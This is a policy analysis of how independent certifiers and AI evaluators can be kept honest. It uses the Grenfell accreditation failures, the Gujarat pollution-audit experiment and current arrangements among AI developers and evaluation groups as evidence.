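UKAS had accredited both the BBA and BRE for years. Its policy required it to assess each of the BBA's 13 product schemes at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the scheme for walls and cladding only once, in 2009. It also planned to watch a BS 8414 test every year from 2011 to 2016, but the inquiry found evidence that it had watched only one, in 2016.

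When UKAS did visit, it tended to look at procedures instead of the technical work. For the BBA, it checked whether staff had followed the steps in the customer's contract. But Arconic's contract described those steps in phrases as short as "behaviour under fire", so a UKAS assessor couldn't use it to tell what the BBA's staff should have done. UKAS also depended on the bodies it accredited to report their own serious faults. In 2014 the BBA learned of a serious misstatement about fire in its K15 certificate, but neither told UKAS nor recorded the fault.

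UKAS remained lenient after the fire. It visited the BBA in July 2017 to examine the Reynobond certificate and demanded only two corrections, both of which the BBA had already planned. Its assessors missed that the fire evidence covered only riveted panels. Their leader had worked for the BBA until 2012. This met UKAS's rule, which required a two-year gap, but the assessment went back to 2008, so it covered years when he still worked there.

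In 2021 a UKAS specialist wrote a critical report on BRE. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without consulting him, then withdrew that version too. He assessed BRE again that summer and made many adverse findings. However, these findings described BRE's current performance, and his observations about its history no longer appeared separately.

The inquiry concluded that UKAS had left "a great deal to trust". It also pointed out that UKAS had little power over bad certifiers. UKAS could suspend or withdraw accreditation, but accreditation was voluntary, so a certifier could do without it. UKAS also considered itself bound by confidentiality and did not publish its reasons for withdrawing accreditation.

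UKAS could have attended BS 8414 tests and checked each step against the published method. Most tests of AI systems have no such method yet, so accreditors of AI assessors may be tempted to check the paperwork instead. But an accreditor can still watch an assessor test a real system and ask them why they made each choice.

The case counts against treating accreditation as sufficient evidence of competence, especially where an authority uses it to justify a shorter check of its own. It does not show that accreditation is useless, because UKAS broke its own rules on how often to assess, and nobody can know what it would have found if it had followed them.

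### What Britain has changed

The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator should assess products and issue certificates itself. The UK government rejected that part because it would create "a new conflict of interest within the regulator", according to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since a regulator that certifies a product may hesitate to admit later that the product is dangerous. But the decision leaves manufacturers paying their certifiers, which is the conflict that the inquiry identified as the root of the BBA's problems.

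The UK government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) instead proposes requiring a licence for every British body that tests or certifies construction products. At present, only those that assess products under mandatory standards need official approval, and the government's central estimate is that these standards cover about 37% of the market. The regulator could restrict a licence or ban a body. It could also certify a product itself in exceptional cases where it has specific safety concerns.

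Under these plans, UKAS's accreditation will be only part of the evidence for a licence. The UK government says an accreditor's role is to check whether a body is competent and follows appropriate processes, not to judge whether construction products are safe. The regulator would review UKAS's performance periodically and set up a board to monitor it. The government also expects UKAS to make more unannounced and random inspections of the bodies it accredits.

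Little of this is in force. In September 2026 the government was still considering the responses to its consultation and intended to legislate "when Parliamentary time allows". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Key takeaways from the third Grenfell progress report* describes an earlier plan to pass the laws between 2027 and 2029, at least ten years after the fire.

UKAS has moved faster with its own changes. Its contracts now make clear that it need not keep information confidential in cases of fraud or danger to people. UKAS says it has applied the important lessons from the fire to its assessments. The UK government acknowledges UKAS's significant programme of reform but wants more evidence that the changes have worked. UKAS will provide some of that evidence if it publishes how often it observes the AI certifiers it accredits at work and what it finds.

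Construction also has a shortage of assessors. For some products that legally need an assessment, no British body can do it, and for many others the UK government calls the waiting times "unacceptably high". The regulator has to compete with manufacturers for laboratory time when it wants to test a suspicious product. Britain therefore plans to build up public testing capacity and to keep recognising assessments that EU-recognised bodies carry out under EU construction law, without requiring those bodies to have a British licence. An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by securing its own testers before most of them are committed to private work.

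### How much should the failures count?

The cases in this section are on record because they went wrong, so they make assessors look worse than a random sample would. Europeans use more than 500,000 kinds of medical device, and very few have caused a scandal like PIP's. The inquiry suspected that the BBA's shortcomings extended to other certificates, but it investigated only two certificates in detail.

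The other certificates weren't necessarily sound. Most manufacturers don't want to hurt their customers and would make safe products without an assessor. Measuring what assessors add requires comparing similar products with and without an outside assessment, which none of these investigations did.

The second defence is that an auditor can't be expected to catch a determined fraud. This is fairly strong in the case of PIP, whose staff falsified records and hid materials, but much weaker for the BBA. The inquiry accepted that Arconic and Kingspan had behaved dishonestly towards the BBA, but found that robust processes would have prevented the deception. An assessor didn't need investigative skills to notice that K15's fire rating had no test data behind it. Assessors who ask for the evidence behind each claim, and refuse to certify the product without it, will stop many frauds as well as honest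 mistakes.

That refusal was harder because the BBA and BRE both wanted to keep their customers. These histories can't show how much of the problem would disappear if somebody else paid the assessors. Experiments on auditors' pay have tested this more directly.

An assessor's failures may be harder to detect in AI than in physical products. When implants rupture or buildings burn, people eventually learn that an assessor has failed. But a certified AI system that wrongly rejects a few more women than men may never cause an event that anyone investigates, so a clean record would be poor evidence that its assessor did good work.

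Regulators could get better evidence by retesting certified AI systems at random, without waiting for complaints. If an authority retested 60 systems and found no serious faults, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all certified systems had a serious fault that its tests can detect. If it found six faulty systems, it could first visit the assessors that certified them.

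## Can an evaluator be independent of the company that pays it?

An evaluator paid by a company can still report honestly, but this is much harder when the company also chooses the evaluator, can replace it and decides what it may see. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory auditors in India, who filed about 80% fewer false reports when the factories no longer chose or paid them and independent experts rechecked their work.

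### How payment can bend a judgement

Letting a developer choose its evaluator can distort the result even if nobody lies. Suppose five evaluators would estimate the failure rate of a developer's safeguards at between 1% and 3%, because they use different methods. A developer that knows those methods can hire the evaluator that will arrive at 1%.

A company's power to switch evaluators puts pressure on the one it pays. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies knew that a bank could go to a competitor if they didn't give its mortgage securities the top rating.

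The company may also buy other services from the evaluator, such as consulting, that are worth far more than the evaluation. An AI developer also controls access to its models, which the evaluator needs for future studies as well as the current one. Brundage and colleagues think banning fees that depend on the findings is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access.

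An evaluator can profit from being lenient with a client if the risk of exposure is low enough. If keeping the client is worth €500,000 to the evaluator, and exposure would cost it €5 million in other business, leniency pays whenever the chance of exposure is below about 10%. An evaluator with only one client has much less to lose if its leniency is exposed.

### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditors measured pollution on three visits and reported to the regulator. To guard against bad auditors, the state certified each four-person team, required relevant degrees and renewed the certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

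The system worked badly anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 plants around two cities, 240 kept the old rules and 233, chosen at random, got new ones:

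- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

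Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Chimney particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

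Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the repeat checks showed that 59% did. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the new scheme.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The 0.21 difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The researchers had good reasons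 to think those readings were real, but the evidence for more honest reports is stronger than the evidence for cleaner plants.

Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few per group for a clear result. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some checks. And an auditor assigned at the old price couldn't afford to measure properly.

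The one piece of evidence about paying for accuracy is that reported pollution, which had been falling under the new rules, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonuses began. But the bonuses weren't randomised, so something else that changed at the start of that year may have caused the jump.

An AI regulator that copies only the central pool therefore can't expect 80% fewer false reports. But the evidence from Gujarat does show that certification, qualifications and a three-year limit were not enough by themselves.

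### Smaller effects, and a study that found none

Payment had a much smaller effect in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. They reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer of the goods paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when somebody on the team had audited the factory before.

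The study compared each factory with itself over time, so the gap doesn't come from lasting differences between factories. But the payer wasn't assigned at random, and nobody rechecked the factories to see which count of violations was right. The audit team's training and gender mix mattered about as much as who paid. Teams with more training reported more violations, and mixed-gender teams reported 7% more than all-male ones. Short and colleagues also cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or had lucrative extra services to sell.

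A well-known accounting study of American companies in financial distress (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who received larger fees, whether for the audit or for other services, were no less likely to warn investors that the company might not survive. The researchers suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their wish to keep the client.

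This doesn't contradict the Gujarat result, because all the American companies paid their own auditors. The study compares large fees with small ones, not payment by the client with payment by someone else. It does suggest that reputation and lawsuits can restrain a paid auditor. These pressures may be weaker for AI evaluators, because investors soon ask why an auditor gave no warning when a company collapses, but few people would ever learn that an evaluator had been too lenient with a hiring tool.

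### Free access, shared staff and vendors of remedies

Some AI evaluators take no payment from developers but still depend on them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR, for example, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluations but does use free model access and computing credits from them. It has responded to concerns about this mainly by disclosing the terms it works under. Its 2025 report on GPT-5, for instance, stated that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

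METR has better terms at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have employee-like access there and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove non-public information, as METR's own October report disclosed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need such access because tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during development. That is probably right, but evaluators whose work relies on access that nobody else has are also more dependent on the developer, because they lose more if it withdraws that access.

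In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics made by the research group Epoch AI. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some problems hidden from OpenAI to check the results. Hidden problems protect a test better than a promise does, though no evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken its promise.

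People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, who found that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. A former insider knows where to look for problems, but may also share the developer's blind spots, own its shares or hope to work there again. A ban on owning shares is easy to enforce, but a waiting period before someone may assess a former employer would shrink an already small pool of qualified people. The waiting period also helps only if it covers work done while that person was there, which UKAS's two-year rule failed to do after the Grenfell fire.

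Some vendors sell both the test and the remedy. In January 2025, researchers at the technology company Cisco reported that all 50 harmful prompts they tried had worked on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Cisco also sells software that filters such prompts. The finding may well be accurate, but such a vendor has a reason to find many faults rather than few. Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, has a different problem because OpenAI announced that it would buy the company. Customers could end up testing an OpenAI model with OpenAI's own tool, in which another OpenAI model judges the replies by default.

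Apollo Research, one of the assessors that OpenAI hired in November, advertises a product called Watcher for monitoring AI systems on its website. It is unclear whether OpenAI uses Watcher, but if it did, Apollo could end up judging safeguards it had sold. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes public reports that test a developer's specific safety claims. Such reports would help outsiders notice a lenient verdict, but the evaluator would still have a financial incentive to give one.

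Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

### Which remedies would work for AI?

| Remedy | Where it is in use | Main cost for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest rules | The EU's AI Act, New York City's hiring law, American audit law | Fewer eligible evaluators |
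| Assignment by an outsider | The Gujarat experiment (at random); the EU Commission, for some AI systems | Staff to run it, and some poor matches |
| Pooled fees | The Gujarat experiment; American drug reviews, in a similar form | A law and a body to collect the money |
| Rotation | Auditors of listed companies in the EU, usually after ten years | Time for each newcomer to learn the developer's systems |
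| Repeat checks | The Gujarat experiment | About 20% more, if one evaluation in five is repeated in full |
| Liability | French courts, over PIP's breast implants | Insurance premiums that small evaluators may not afford |
| Insurers as customers | Early American tests of electrical goods | Premiums, and no cover for the largest disasters |
| Public evaluators | The EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute | Tens of millions a year for a capable institute |

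Lawmakers usually start with conflict-of-interest rules. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits, starting in 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. California's SB 813, enacted in September, lets evaluators apply for a state designation that requires independence, but developers don't have to hire designated evaluators. Such rules can exclude an evaluator that owns shares in the developer or earns most of its money from it, but they do little to stop a developer from picking the most lenient of several eligible evaluators.

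Kalkar and colleagues would take that choice away. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a committee would choose each evaluator for its expertise and lack of conflicts. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict, but could not pick the replacement. The authors all work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from such a fund. They model the fund partly on the fees that support the American board overseeing company auditors. But those fees pay for the board, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so Gujarat is the closer precedent.

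Cost is unlikely to prevent a shared fund from paying evaluators. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a six-person team at $500,000 per person per year, the fund would need $18 million a year, plus $3.6 million to repeat a fifth of the work. Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to spend at least $2 billion between them over five years. A voluntary fund would be less secure, because its largest contributors could threaten to leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online posts, is paid through a separate trust, but Meta still has to top up the trust.

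Purely random assignment suits factories better than frontier AI, because any competent auditor can sample waste water, but a cybersecurity team can't judge biological risks. It would be better to choose at random among evaluators qualified for the particular risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know the client, as an AI evaluator does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that with rotation, every new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Rotating individual staff while keeping the same organisation would reduce this problem, and could still bring in people without old ties to the developer.

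Repeat checks deter best when an evaluator has many clients. If 20% of evaluations are repeated at random, an evaluator with ten clients has about an 89% chance of facing at least one check, but one with three clients has only a 49% chance. Because there are so few frontier developers, the share of evaluations repeated would have to be higher.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus would also be risky in AI evaluation. Two laboratories can measure the same waste water by the same method, but two AI evaluators may disagree because one found a danger that the other missed, and a bonus for agreement would then punish the better evaluator. It would be safer to replay recorded tests to expose invented results, and to plant known faults to see whether evaluators can find them.

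Liability would give an evaluator a reason to be careful even when its client prefers otherwise. A federal draft bill of June 2026 would instead protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, so a careless evaluator would have little reason to fear being sued. Unlimited liability would also be a mistake, because no small non-profit could pay for a catastrophe. A cap on damages would help, as would protection from lawsuits by developers that dislike an honest report.

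Insurers would want accurate evaluations because they pay for accidents. American fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electrical goods were starting fires. Insurer funding could also work for ordinary AI failures, such as a customer-service system that gives costly wrong advice. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

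Public evaluators aren't paid by developers, but they may still need their cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute has relied largely on developers volunteering access to unreleased models. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but its evaluation unit is small. Governments also have their own interests, such as the success of a national AI company.

The EU could test a version of the Gujarat package without creating a new institution. Under Article 75(1e) of the AI Act, the Commission assigns certain assessments to a notified body, but the provider pays that body directly. A provider that can bargain over the fee could still push it too low for thorough work. The Commission could publish a fixed fee scale that covers proper testing, and pay a second body to repeat some assessments without notice.
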